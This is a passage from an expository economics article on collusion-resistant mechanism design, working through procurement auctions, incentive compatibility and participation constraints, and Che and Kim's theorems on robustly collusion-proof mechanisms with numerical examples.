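# Incentive-compatible rewards when some agents may collude

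## What honest reporting and willing participation require, and what collusion changes

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to reach a decision when the people who know the relevant facts have their own interests in the outcome. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision and a payment to each of them. The *principal* designs the rule and pays the rewards, and the *agents* make the reports. Auctions are the most familiar mechanisms, but procurement tenders and schemes that pay people for forecasts or reviews are mechanisms too.

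In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion of *incentive compatibility* for rules that leave agents no reason to expect a profit from false reports, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the field. Most work on truthful mechanisms since then assumes that each agent acts alone. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, trace that assumption to the field's founding auction papers and point to Treasury auctions and American spectrum auctions in which collusion had significant effects. A rule that makes honesty the best choice for each agent acting alone can still fail when a few agents agree on what to report and split the proceeds.

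### One buyer and two suppliers

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, use an example in which a buyer needs one job done and can hire either of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the two costs are independent. Only the supplier knows its own cost, which is called its *type*. Both suppliers bid, and the lower bidder does the job. The buyer pays the winner the amount of the higher bid, a payment called a *transfer*. The winner's payoff is the transfer minus its cost, and the loser's payoff is zero.

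If a supplier whose cost is 0.4 wins with a bid of 0.4, its rival's bid sets the price, so its own bid decides only whether it gets the job. Raising its bid to 0.6 changes the outcome only when the rival bids between 0.4 and 0.6, and the supplier then loses a job that would have earned it a profit. Lowering its bid to 0.2 changes the outcome only when the rival bids between 0.2 and 0.4, and the supplier then wins a job that pays less than the work costs. An honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the rival bids.

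The buyer pays 2/3 on average, the expected value of the higher of the two costs. Che and Kim note that no other rule does better for the buyer when the suppliers act separately. The job costs the winner 1/3 on average, and the remaining 1/3 is the *information rent*, the profit an agent must receive to reveal its type.

Two conditions describe what the example achieves. Write $\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s type and $\theta_{-i}$ for everyone else's. Let $q$ be the decision that follows from the reports, $s_i$ the agent's benefit from that decision (a cost counts as a negative benefit) and $t_i$ its transfer. If all agents report honestly, an agent that knows its own type expects

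$$U_i(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[s_i(q(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta)+t_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\big].$$

The mechanism is *incentive compatible* (IC) if no agent, whatever its type $\theta_i$, can expect more than $U_i(\theta_i)$ by reporting a different type when the others report honestly. It is *individually rational* (IR) if $U_i(\theta_i)$ is at least what the agent would get by staying out. In the auction, a supplier with cost $\theta$ expects $(1-\theta)^2/2$, or 0.18 at a cost of 0.4. This is never negative, and staying out yields zero, so the auction is individually rational.

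We can consider only rules that ask agents directly for their types without losing generality. By the *revelation principle*, the principal can ask for types and then carry out the actions the agents would have taken in the equilibrium of a more elaborate rule. IC is always relative to some notion of equilibrium, as Georgiadis's definition in *Mechanism Design & Optimal Auctions* makes explicit. The condition above assumes that the other agents are honest. The auction satisfies a stricter version, in which honesty is best whatever the others bid.

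### Before, between and after

A designer can impose these conditions at three stages. An agent does not yet know its own type at the *ex ante* stage, knows only its own type at the *interim* stage, and knows all types at the *ex post* stage. A supplier in the auction expects a payoff of 1/6 ex ante. If its cost is 0.4, it expects 0.18 at the interim stage, and ex post it receives either nothing or the difference between its rival's bid and 0.4. Boutilier, in lecture slides on such games, describes the interim figure as the agent's best prediction of its payoff, since players do not know one another's types when they act. IC and IR without a qualifier refer to the interim stage.

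Definitions of efficiency also depend on the choice of moment. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguished six concepts by the stage at which welfare is measured and by whether they include incentive constraints. Participation constraints are weaker at earlier stages. An agent that never loses ex post cannot expect to lose at the interim stage, and an agent that expects no interim loss, whatever its type, expects none ex ante, but the converses do not hold.

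A small change to the auction shows the gap. Suppose that costs take only the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with equal chances, and that the buyer adds a clause. It collects 0.1 from any supplier whose rival bids 0.4 or less, and it pays 0.1 to any supplier whose rival bids 0.6 or more. No supplier can influence its own adjustment, so honest bidding remains best. The adjustment averages zero, so every type expects exactly what it expected before. For a supplier with cost 0.4 the payoffs are these:

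| Rival's bid | Payoff from the auction | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 (a tie) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The supplier's expected payoff is 0.15, so it takes part willingly, but it makes a loss half the time. The rule is individually rational but not *ex post IR*, which requires that an agent do at least as well by taking part as by staying out, whatever the others' types are.

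*Ex post IC* likewise requires honest reporting to be best for every realisation of the others' types. Here too, a rule can satisfy IC but fail the ex post condition. For example, with costs again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the buyer could hire the supplier that reports the lower cost and pay it the midpoint between its report and 1. A supplier with cost 0.4 that reports $r$ wins with probability $1-r$ and then earns $(1+r)/2-0.4$. Its expected profit is the product of the two, which is largest at $r=0.4$, where it equals 0.18, the same as in the auction. So honesty is best on average. But if the supplier learned that its rival had reported 0.9, it would want to report just under 0.9 and be paid almost 0.95 instead of 0.7.

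These distinctions matter more when agents may collude, because an interim guarantee holds only on average and assumes that the other agents report honestly. In the table, a rival that always bids 0.2 turns an expected gain of 0.15 into a certain loss of 0.1.

### Agreements behind the principal's back

A *coalition* is a set of agents who can coordinate their reports. In an auction, it is usually called a *ring*. An agent who does not belong to it is an *outsider*, and the members' private agreement is a *side contract*. In Che and Kim's model, the members tell an organiser their types, and the side contract then sets what they report to the principal and what they pay one another. These side payments sum to zero. The members may also pass the job or the goods among themselves afterwards, if neither the principal nor the outsiders can detect it.

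In the two-supplier auction, the suppliers can easily find a profitable way to collude. Suppose their costs are 0.4 and 0.7. With honest bids, the lower-cost supplier wins, receives 0.7 and earns 0.3. If the higher-cost supplier bids 1 instead, the winner receives 1 and earns 0.6, and it can give half of the extra 0.3 to the other supplier. Because neither knows the other's cost, Che and Kim have them hold a private knockout auction beforehand to decide who will bid uncontested. The buyer then pays 1, compared with an average of 2/3 under honest bidding.

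This is consistent with the argument that honest bidding is best for each supplier. The higher-cost supplier loses nothing by bidding 1, since it would not have won anyway. All the benefit of its inflated bid goes to the other supplier, which shares it through the side payment. The higher-cost supplier also has no reason to break the agreement by undercutting its partner, because it would have to bid below 0.4 to win and would then be paid 0.4 for a job that costs it 0.7.

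In general, a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out profitable collusion. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own, but several players may still gain by changing theirs together. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives a game in which every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. All picking 0 is an equilibrium because a lone deviator drops from 1 to 0, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

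### What a designer may want

One protection limits the coalition's gain. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of markets in which software agents hire one another, define it with two numbers, a bound $\tau$ on the size of the coalition and a bound $B$ on its gain. Let $\sigma^*$ be the intended strategies, such as honest reporting. A mechanism is $(\tau,B)$-collusion-resistant if every coalition $C$ of at most $\tau$ agents, using any admissible joint strategy $\sigma_C$, satisfies

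$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in C}u_i(\sigma_C,\sigma^*_{-C})\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in C}u_i(\sigma^*)\Big]\le B.$$

If the buyer refuses bids above 1, the two-supplier auction satisfies this with $B=0$ for $\tau=1$, meaning that honesty is best for a supplier acting alone. For $\tau=2$, the smallest valid $B$ is 1/3, the average difference between the higher cost and 1. Goldberg and Hartline's notion of truthfulness for coalitions of up to $t$ agents sets the permitted gain to zero.

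The inequality adds up the members' payoffs because members can compensate one another. Suppose that a joint lie raises one member's payoff by 10 and lowers another's by 1. An older criterion, *group strategyproofness*, permits the lie because it rules out only manipulations that help some member and hurt none. Goldberg and Hartline object that the member who gains can compensate the one who loses. *k-resilience*, in the form given in *Gamu Blue* (2024), is too strict for agents who can make side payments. It requires that no coalition of up to $k$ players be able to raise even one member's payoff, so it rules out a deviation that raises one member's payoff by 10 and lowers another's by 12, which no coalition that pools its payoffs would choose.

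Resilience to collusion also depends on which strategies the coalition is allowed to use. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) calls it unreasonable to consider an equilibrium resilient if coalition members could destroy it by talking to each other. In blockchain fee auctions, the coalition may include the miner, who runs the auction by choosing which transactions to process. *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2024) defines resistance against a coalition of a miner and up to $c$ bidders.

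A designer may care more about what the principal loses than about what the coalition gains. Che and Kim's collusion-proof condition, for example, allows collusion as long as the principal's expected payoff stays the same. A designer may also want outsiders to be able to ignore the coalition because honest participation remains their best choice. This requirement is weaker than *immunity*, Halpern's term for an equilibrium in which deviators cannot make anyone else worse off, because a coalition may reduce an outsider's profit even when honest reporting is still the outsider's best choice.

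No one of these protections brings another with it, as five small cases establish.

| Case | No coalition can gain | Principal loses nothing | Outsiders still do best by taking part honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining table | yes | (no principal) | no |
| Inspectors on a flat fee | yes | no | yes |
| Lowest-bid auction, two of three suppliers collude | no | no | yes |
| Fixed price, one item, three buyers | no | yes | yes, with less profit |
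| Fixed price with a wager attached | no | yes | no |

In Halpern's bargaining-table example, each player gets 2 if everyone stays. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but once one player has left, the others do better to leave as well.

Suppose a buyer pays three inspectors a flat fee to report on a shipment, whatever they write. No group of inspectors can earn more by lying, and each inspector who reports honestly keeps the fee. But two inspectors who agree to pass every shipment can still leave the buyer with faulty goods. Limiting a coalition's gain does not limit the principal's loss, because the coalition need not receive what the principal loses.

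In the lowest-bid auction with three suppliers, the buyer pays the winner the second-lowest bid. Suppose two suppliers with costs of 0.4 and 0.6 collude, and the outsider's cost is 0.8. If the supplier with cost 0.6 bids 1, the buyer pays 0.8 instead of 0.6. The outsider still faces a lowest rival bid of 0.4, so its position does not change. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, prove the corresponding result for sales of several identical items under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which generalises this kind of pricing. Collusion there can lower revenue and total welfare, but it never lowers an outsider's payoff.

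Collusion has a different effect when the price is fixed and supply is limited. Suppose a seller offers one item at a price of 5 and draws the winner at random from those who claim it. A ring has two members, who value the item at 9 and 3, and an outsider values it at 8. If everyone claims honestly, only the member with value 9 and the outsider enter the draw, with expected profits of 2 and 1.5. If the member with value 3 also enters, planning to pass the item on, the ring's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and its expected profit rises to about 2.67, while the outsider's falls to 1. The seller receives 5 either way, and the outsider still does best by entering.

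In the last case, a buyer orders one job from each of three suppliers, A, B and C, at a fixed price of 1 per job. Costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer also asks A for its cost and uses the answer only to move money between B and C. If A reports a cost below 1/2, C pays B 0.1; otherwise, B pays C 0.1. When A reports honestly, these transfers average zero, so every supplier is willing to take part, whatever its cost. If A and B collude, A always reports a cost below 1/2. The buyer still pays 3 in total, but C now receives only 0.9, so with a cost of 0.95 it would lose 0.05 and would rather stay out.

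If C foresees this and withdraws, the buyer loses a job after all. Che and Kim include the outsiders' IC and IR in their condition for coalitions that leave some agents out, because an outsider that anticipates the manipulation may lie or refuse to participate, which can lower the principal's payoff. Ex post IC and ex post IR give outsiders no reason to do either when an agent's payoff depends only on its own type and on the reports. If honest participation is best against every combination of reports the others might make, it is also best against the combination a coalition picks. The plain lowest-bid auction has this property, but the version with the 0.1 adjustment does not, even though honest suppliers expect the same payoff from both.

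## Procurement when all suppliers may collude

In the two-supplier auction, collusion raises the buyer's payment from 2/3 on average to 1. Both suppliers collude, so there is no outsider to protect and the buyer bears the whole loss. Che and Kim remove this loss by changing who pays whom.

### A fixed payment to the losing bidder

In Che and Kim's replacement, each supplier names the payment it wants, and the lower bidder still does the job. The buyer always pays the loser 2/3, and the loser pays the winner the amount the winner bid. The loser keeps the difference if that bid is below 2/3 and covers the shortfall if it is above. Che and Kim compare the loser to a prime contractor that outsources the work.

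Suppliers no longer bid their costs. In the only equilibrium, a supplier with cost $\theta$ bids $1/2+\theta/3$, so bids range from 1/2 to 5/6. To check this, suppose that the rival follows the formula and that a supplier with cost $\theta$ bids as if its cost were $r$. With probability $1-r$ the rival's cost is higher than $r$, and the supplier wins and earns $1/2+r/3-\theta$. If the rival's cost $x$ is below $r$, the supplier loses the auction and keeps 2/3 minus the rival's bid, or $1/6-x/3$. Its expected profit is therefore

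$$(1-r)\Big(\frac12+\frac r3-\theta\Big)+\int_0^r\Big(\frac16-\frac x3\Big)dx=\frac12-\theta+r\theta-\frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $\theta-r$, so the best choice is $r=\theta$, which yields $(1-\theta)^2/2$. Bids outside the range don't help. A bid below 1/2 wins for certain but earns less than a bid of 1/2, and a bid above 5/6 has the same effect as a bid of 5/6. The expected profit is the same as in the original auction, so suppliers are just as willing to take part. The buyer now pays 2/3 every time instead of 2/3 on average.

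Suppose the costs are 0.4 and 0.7, as in the earlier example of collusion. The suppliers bid about 0.633 and 0.733. The winner earns 0.233 and the loser keeps 0.033, for a joint profit of 0.267. No other pair of bids can raise it. Payments between the suppliers cancel out, so their joint profit is 2/3 minus the cost of whichever supplier does the job, and the lower-cost supplier already does it. In the original auction, these suppliers could double their joint profit by colluding.

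The suppliers bear the risk that the buyer avoids. The loser receives 2/3 but may have to pay the winner as much as 5/6, so it can lose up to 1/6. It makes a loss whenever the winner's cost is above 1/2, which is a quarter of the time. Winners can also lose money. A supplier with cost 0.9 bids 0.8 and makes a loss of 0.1 if it wins. It still expects a profit of 0.005, because it nearly always loses the auction and on average gains when it does. Individual rationality therefore holds at the interim stage but not ex post.

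Rearranging the payments between the suppliers could not fix this. If both costs exceed 2/3, which happens one time in nine under this cost distribution, the job costs more than the buyer pays, so at least one supplier must make a loss. Ex post IC also fails, because a supplier that knew its rival's bid would often want to bid just below it.

### The general construction

Che and Kim extend the idea to any decision that affects risk-neutral agents, who care only about their average payoff. They assume a coalition can use only *feasible* side contracts, in which members have reason to tell the organiser their true types and each member, knowing its type, expects at least what it would get by staying out of the principal's mechanism. The principal faces the same two constraints, IC and IR, when designing a mechanism for agents who don't collude. A mechanism is *robustly collusion-proof* if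 the principal's expected payoff is the same under every feasible side contract as under honest reporting.

The definition allows for a powerful coalition. Its organiser may maximise the members' total profit or favour one member at the expense of the rest. A member may receive less than it would from honest play, as long as it gets at least what it would by staying out. The result also holds if the side payments balance only on average, which lets the coalition borrow from elsewhere.

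In Theorem 1, Che and Kim assume that types are independent, so an agent learns nothing about the others' types from its own. They prove that a robustly collusion-proof mechanism can then give the principal any expected payoff attainable without collusion, including the highest. Types may be discrete or continuous, and an agent's type may consist of several numbers.

The proof builds the mechanism explicitly. Start from any mechanism that satisfies IC and IR, with decision rule $q$ and transfers $t_i$, and write $v(q)$ for the principal's benefit from the decision. The new mechanism keeps $q$ and replaces the transfers with

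$$\hat t_i(\theta)=\kappa_i v(q(\theta))+m_i(\theta_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}m_j(\theta_j)-\rho_i,$$

where

$$m_i(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[t_i(\theta)-\kappa_i v(q(\theta))\big].$$

The numbers $\kappa_i$ add up to 1, so the first term gives each agent a share of the principal's benefit. The second term restores the agent's expected payment to its original level. The third term splits the cost of this adjustment equally among the other agents. Because types are independent, an agent expects to contribute the same amount to the others' adjustments whatever its own type, and the constant $\rho_i$ cancels that amount.

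The new transfers have two properties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}[\hat t_i(\theta)]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}[t_i(\theta)]\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i\hat t_i(\theta)=v(q(\theta))-V,$$

where $V$ is the principal's expected payoff under the original mechanism. By the first property, each agent's expected payment given its type is unchanged, so IC and IR still hold. By the second, the principal receives $V$ for every combination of reports, and no coordinated lie can alter that amount. Che and Kim describe this as "selling the firm" to the agents. The agents pay a fixed price and become *residual claimants*, who keep whatever surplus remains and bear all its variation.

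In the two-supplier example with equal shares, supplier 1 receives $1/3+(\theta_2^2-\theta_1^2)/2$ under this formula, and supplier 2 receives the rest of the 2/3. With costs of 0.4 and 0.7, they receive about 0.498 and 0.168. The buyer's protection and the suppliers' expected profits are the same as in the version with bids, but the suppliers' possible losses are larger. If both costs are close to 1, the supplier that does the job receives about 1/3 and loses about 2/3, whereas a supplier never loses more than 1/6 in the version with bids.

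Instead of dealing with the suppliers one by one, the buyer could pay 2/3 to a consortium run by someone who does not know the costs, and the consortium would hold its own auction. Handing the contract to one of the suppliers is less safe. Che and Kim cite earlier work in which this kind of delegation does as well as direct contracting if the buyer can observe each supplier's output and the chosen supplier must commit before it talks to the others. Che and Kim themselves find that collusion does not make delegation more attractive.

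Theorem 1 generalises a result from the research that introduced this way of modelling collusion. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) characterised the contracts that withstand collusion between agents who do not know each other's types. Che and Kim credit it with showing that preventing collusion costs the principal nothing when types are independent, in a model with two agents and two possible types each. The result requires that the principal be free to use non-anonymous contracts, whose payments depend on who sent which report, as Laffont and Martimort (1998) explain in the working version of a later paper, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*.

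### Rents inside the coalition

Selling the firm seems open to another kind of manipulation. The agents keep all the surplus beyond $V$, so they want to maximize the total surplus, while the principal often prefers a decision rule that gives up some of it. The opening example avoids this conflict because the buyer values the job at more than 2, so it is worth buying whatever the suppliers' costs are.

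Suppose instead that the buyer values the job at 1. Without collusion, its best rule is to hire the cheaper supplier only if that supplier's cost is at most 1/2. The buyer gives up some worthwhile jobs but saves on information rent, the profit it must leave a supplier to keep it honest. If the job could go ahead at a cost of 0.9, a supplier with cost 0.3 would gain more by exaggerating its cost, so the buyer would have to leave it a larger profit. Under the limit of 1/2, the buyer's expected payoff is 5/12, or about 0.417.

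In the collusion-proof version, the buyer receives 5/12 in every case. The suppliers together receive 7/12 if the job goes ahead and pay the buyer 5/12 if it does not. Two suppliers with costs of 0.6 would therefore rather report a cost below 1/2 and do the job, because together they would lose about 0.017 instead of 0.417.

The organiser of the coalition does not know that the costs are 0.6, however. It has to ask, and a supplier can exaggerate its cost to the organiser just as it could to the buyer. If the coalition wants the job to go ahead more often, it must leave its own members the same rents that the buyer would have had to leave them. The averages for several limits are these:

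| Highest cost at which the job goes ahead | Total surplus | Left after the buyer takes 0.417 | Rent that members must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.385 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| 1/2 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 3/4 | 0.656 | 0.240 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

The coalition has enough money only at the limit of 1/2. The buyer chose that limit because it maximises surplus minus rent, at 0.417. At any other limit, surplus minus rent is smaller but the buyer still takes 0.417, so the coalition runs a deficit. Che and Kim give the argument for the general case and liken it to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that perfectly efficient trade between a buyer and a seller who don't know each other's values would also run a deficit. But in the collusion-proof mechanism, the principal creates the deficit on purpose.

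This argument limits what the coalition can gain, while the constant payoff protects the buyer. If the suppliers knew each other's costs, they would not have to pay each other information rent. They could then do the job whatever their costs and share 0.250 on average instead of 0.167, and the buyer would still receive 0.417.

Early studies of collusion often assumed that coalition members could freely learn each other's information. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, objects that these studies never made clear why the principal could not learn it the same way. If members cannot verify one another's claims, their ignorance of each other's information makes collusion harder.

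In this model, an uninformed third party organises the collusion. In practice, a supplier is more likely to propose it, and the proposal may reveal something about that supplier's cost. Che and Kim show that the buyer can still secure its best payoff when one of two suppliers makes the offer. They assume that types are independent and drawn from a finite set, that an ex post IC mechanism can achieve the optimal outcome efficiently, and that beliefs are *passive*, meaning that nobody infers anything about a supplier's cost from its refusal to collude.

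### When one supplier's cost is informative about another's

Costs are often correlated, for example because the suppliers buy the same materials. Crémer and McLean proved in 1988 that when suppliers don't collude, the buyer can typically use this correlation to obtain the efficient outcome and leave the suppliers no rent. The buyer does this by treating each supplier's report as evidence about the others' costs.

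Suppose a buyer orders one job from each of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is 1 or 2 with equal chances, and the two costs coincide 60 per cent of the time. The buyer bases each supplier's payment only on the other's report. A supplier pays the buyer 1 if the other reports a cost of 1, and receives 4 if the other reports 2. A supplier with cost 1 expects to receive $0.6\times(-1)+0.4\times4=1$, and a supplier with cost 2 expects $0.4\times(-1)+0.6\times4=2$, so each expects to cover its cost exactly. Neither can gain by lying alone, since its report does not affect its own payment. The buyer pays 3 on average, which equals the average total cost.

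This scheme fails if the suppliers collude. If both always report 2, each receives 4 and the buyer pays 8. Collusion costs the buyer more when the suppliers' costs are less correlated, because the payments must be more extreme to separate the two types. If the costs coincide only 51 per cent of the time, a supplier that reports 2 must receive 26.5 when the other also reports 2 and pay 23.5 when the other reports 1, so collusion costs the buyer 53.

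Fixing the total payment does not work here. Suppose the buyer always pays 3 in total and treats the suppliers alike. When their reports agree, each gets 1.5. When one reports 1 and the other reports 2, the first must get 0.25 and the second 2.75 for suppliers of both types to break even. A supplier with cost 1 would then lie, because claiming a cost of 2 raises its expected payment from 1 to $0.6\times2.75+0.4\times1.5=2.25$.

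In the published version of their paper on correlation, Laffont and Martimort (2000) show that collusion between two agents with positively correlated types makes the principal worse off. The principal is a government providing a public good, and each agent has either a high or a low valuation of it. Without collusion, the government can supply the efficient amount and leave the agents no rent. When the correlation is weak, the best collusion-proof contract supplies less than the efficient amount unless both agents have high valuations, and an agent with a high valuation keeps some rent.

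When the correlation is zero, collusion does not hurt the government, but the government cannot reach the efficient outcome even without collusion. When the correlation is positive but very small, the government could reach that outcome if the agents acted separately, but collusion removes nearly all of this improvement. In Laffont and Martimort's analysis, the optimal contract therefore changes continuously at zero correlation when agents can collude and jumps when they cannot.

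At the other extreme, when the two valuations almost always agree, the government can nearly attain the efficient outcome despite collusion. It provides nothing if the reports differ, which rarely happens when the agents report honestly. This works because the agents cannot verify each other's valuations. Laffont and Martimort find that if the agents could, the best contract would provide the same amount whenever at least one agent reported a low valuation, and would make little use of the reports.

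Che and Kim show that with more than two agents, preventing collusion still costs the principal nothing for most patterns of correlation. They look for transfers with the same two properties as before, which they write as linear equations. When types are correlated, an agent's expectation about the others depends on its own type, so the new transfers must give the same expected payment as the old ones for every combination of true type and report.

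For two agents with two types each, that makes eight equations, four per agent. Keeping the principal's payoff constant at each of the four combinations of reports adds four more. The mechanism sets one payment to each agent for each combination, or eight payments, so there are 12 equations in eight unknowns. Adding an agent multiplies the number of payments but only adds to the number of equations for expected payments. With a third agent who has three types, there are 12 combinations and 36 payments. Expected payments then require 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 equations and the constant payoff requires 12, so there are 29 equations in 36 unknowns.

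Counting is only a rough guide. If the third agent has two types instead of three, there are 24 payments and 20 equations, yet a solution typically does not exist, because the equations overlap in ways that make them inconsistent. The condition that Che and Kim use is that some pair of agents $i$ and $j$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}\Pi_i\\ \Pi_j\end{pmatrix}=\operatorname{rank}(\Pi_i)+\operatorname{rank}(\Pi_j)-1.$$

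Each row of the matrix $\Pi_i$ gives the probability of each combination of reports for one true type and one report of agent $i$, assuming the others are honest. Roughly, the condition requires that a lie by one of the two agents produce a different distribution of reports from any that the other could produce.

Che and Kim prove in Theorem 2 that when types are correlated and this condition holds, a robustly collusion-proof mechanism can again give the principal any payoff attainable without collusion. They use a result by Kosenok and Severinov to show that the condition holds for almost all probability distributions with four or more agents, and with three if at least one has more than two types. The buyer can then usually leave the suppliers no rent even when all of them collude. The theorem does not cover collusion among only some of the suppliers, which Che and Kim leave as an open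 problem for correlated types.

### Risk, money and shared beliefs

Both theorems assume risk-neutral agents. A risk-averse supplier would demand extra compensation for the chance of a loss, and the buyer would have to weigh that compensation against the savings from preventing collusion. The theorems still hold if the buyer is risk-averse, because its payoff is constant.

The suppliers must also be able to bear losses. In the version where the buyer values the job at 1, they owe the buyer 5/12 when no work is done. In the opening example, suppliers that could not bear any loss would accept a fixed total payment only if it covered the highest possible cost, so the buyer would have to pay 1, the same amount it pays when suppliers collude in the ordinary auction.

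The suppliers must also join the procurement before they collude. Che and Kim note that if suppliers could first agree on whether to take part, they might refuse whenever their costs exceeded 2/3. Their *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) studies this form of collusion.

The last condition is that the principal and the agents share correct beliefs about how likely each type is. In the opening example, the buyer needs these beliefs to set the price at 2/3. If costs were in fact spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, the ordinary auction with honest bids would cost only 1/3 on average, half the fixed payment. If they were spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the cheaper supplier's cost would average 2/3, so the fixed payment would leave nothing on average for the suppliers' information rent. Suppliers that knew this could not all be willing to take part. In the ordinary auction, the average price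 would rise to 5/6 without the buyer having to know that costs had changed.

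## Procurement when only some suppliers may collude

Local construction firms that meet regularly through a trade association may collude on a tender, while firms from elsewhere bid on their own. Che and Kim use this case to introduce coalitions that leave some agents out. Such a coalition can take money from the buyer or from the suppliers outside it. Fixing the buyer's total payment protects the buyer when all suppliers collude, but it doesn't protect a supplier outside the coalition.

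Suppliers outside the ring don't always need protection from collusion. In the lowest-bid auction, collusion leaves their payoffs unchanged. Che and Kim note that outsiders may even benefit in a first-price auction, where the winning supplier receives its own bid, because the ring's members no longer undercut one another.

### A fixed total that an outsider helps to pay

Che and Kim give no numerical example of partial collusion, so the figures here are new calculations that extend their opening auction. Three suppliers have independent costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer values the job at more than 2. The lowest bidder does the job and receives the second-lowest bid. With honest bids, the buyer pays 1/2 on average, and each supplier expects a profit of 1/12.

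Now suppose suppliers 1 and 2 collude. The one with the higher cost bids 1, and the other bids its true cost, $c$. The buyer pays the higher of $c$ and supplier 3's cost, which averages 7/12. The pair's joint profit rises from 1/6 to 1/4, entirely at the buyer's expense.

The mechanism that Che and Kim designed for collusion among all suppliers would keep the buyer's payment at 1/2. Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the average amount that a supplier with cost $\theta$ receives in the auction, counting zero when it loses. This is

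$$\tau(\theta)=\frac{(1-\theta)^2(1+2\theta)}{3},$$

which falls from 1/3 at a cost of 0 to nothing at a cost of 1. For three suppliers, one version of the mechanism pays supplier 1

$$\frac16+\tau(\theta_1)-\frac{\tau(\theta_2)+\tau(\theta_3)}{2},$$

and pays the others by the same formula. A supplier that reports a lower cost receives more, and its two rivals each pay half of the increase. If the rivals report honestly, the deduction averages 1/6 and cancels the constant.

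Suppliers 1 and 2 can exploit the deduction. If their costs are 0.4 and 0.7, supplier 2 can also report 0.4. The same supplier still does the job, but the pair receives 0.072 more and supplier 3 receives 0.072 less. If the higher-cost member always copies its partner's report, supplier 3 receives 1/15 less on average, whatever its own cost. If that cost exceeded about 0.42, supplier 3 would expect a loss and prefer to stay out.

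The members can carry out this plan even though they don't know each other's costs. Each member still does the job exactly as often as before, so the information rents stay the same, and the pair has more money to cover them.

### Theorem 3

When a coalition leaves some agents out, Che and Kim's condition of robust collusion-proofness also requires honest participation to remain incentive compatible (IC) and individually rational (IR) for the outsiders. The side contract has to satisfy IC and IR only for the coalition's members, because the coalition has no interest in the outsiders' constraints.

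Their Theorem 3 assumes that types are independent and that the principal can name two agents, $i$ and $j$, who belong to the coalition. It also assumes that some mechanism achieves the desired payoff while satisfying ex post IR and ex post IC. Write $\underline U_k(\theta_k)$ for what agent $k$ gets by staying out. The two conditions are then

$$s_k(q(\theta),\theta)+t_k(\theta)\ge \underline U_k(\theta_k)$$

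and

$$s_k(q(\theta),\theta)+t_k(\theta)\ge s_k(q(\theta_k',\theta_{-k}),\theta)+t_k(\theta_k',\theta_{-k}),$$

for every agent $k$, every combination of types $\theta$ and every false report $\theta_k'$.

Given these assumptions, the principal can get the same expected payoff from a mechanism that is robustly collusion-proof with respect to any coalition containing both $i$ and $j$, from just those two to all the agents. Neither the principal nor the agents outside the coalition need to know who is in it.

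The proof starts from the ex post mechanism and changes the payments of only $i$ and $j$. Every other agent keeps its original transfer $t_k$. Let

$$W(\theta)=v(q(\theta))-\sum_{k\ne i,j}t_k(\theta)$$

be the principal's benefit from the decision after paying everyone except $i$ and $j$. Agent $i$ now receives

$$\bar t_i(\theta)=\tfrac12W(\theta)+\mathbb E_{\theta_{-i}}\big[t_i-\tfrac12W\big]-\mathbb E_{\theta_{-j}}\big[t_j-\tfrac12W\big]-\mathbb E\big[\tfrac12W-t_j\big],$$

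and agent $j$ receives the same expression with $i$ and $j$ exchanged.

The first term gives agent $i$ half of $W$. The other terms restore each agent's original expected payment, as in the construction for collusion among all agents, but here only $i$ and $j$ fund the adjustments. Honest participation therefore remains an equilibrium if nobody colludes.

Adding the two payments gives $\bar t_i+\bar t_j=W-V$, where $V$ is the principal's original expected payoff. After paying the other agents and then these two, the principal keeps exactly $V$, whatever the agents report.

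Honest participation is still best for outsiders because their transfer rule has not changed, and the ex post conditions already made it best under that rule for every combination of reports, including any the coalition might choose. The principal need not know who else is in the coalition, because agents other than $i$ and $j$ have the same transfer rule whether or not they collude.

### An outsider whose costs the coalition knows better

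This last step is valid when an agent's payoff depends only on its own type and the decision. Che and Kim's model also allows one agent's type to affect another's payoff directly. In that case, the ex post conditions guarantee that honesty is best when the other agents report their true types, but not when they misreport.

Suppose only supplier 3 can do an excavation job, which costs it 0.3 in soft ground and 0.7 in hard ground. The two ground types are equally likely, and only supplier 1 has surveyed the site. The buyer hires supplier 3 and pays it the cost implied by supplier 1's report, and suppliers 1 and 2 receive nothing. This rule is ex post IR because supplier 3 always breaks even when supplier 1 reports honestly. It is also ex post IC because supplier 1's report does not affect its own payoff.

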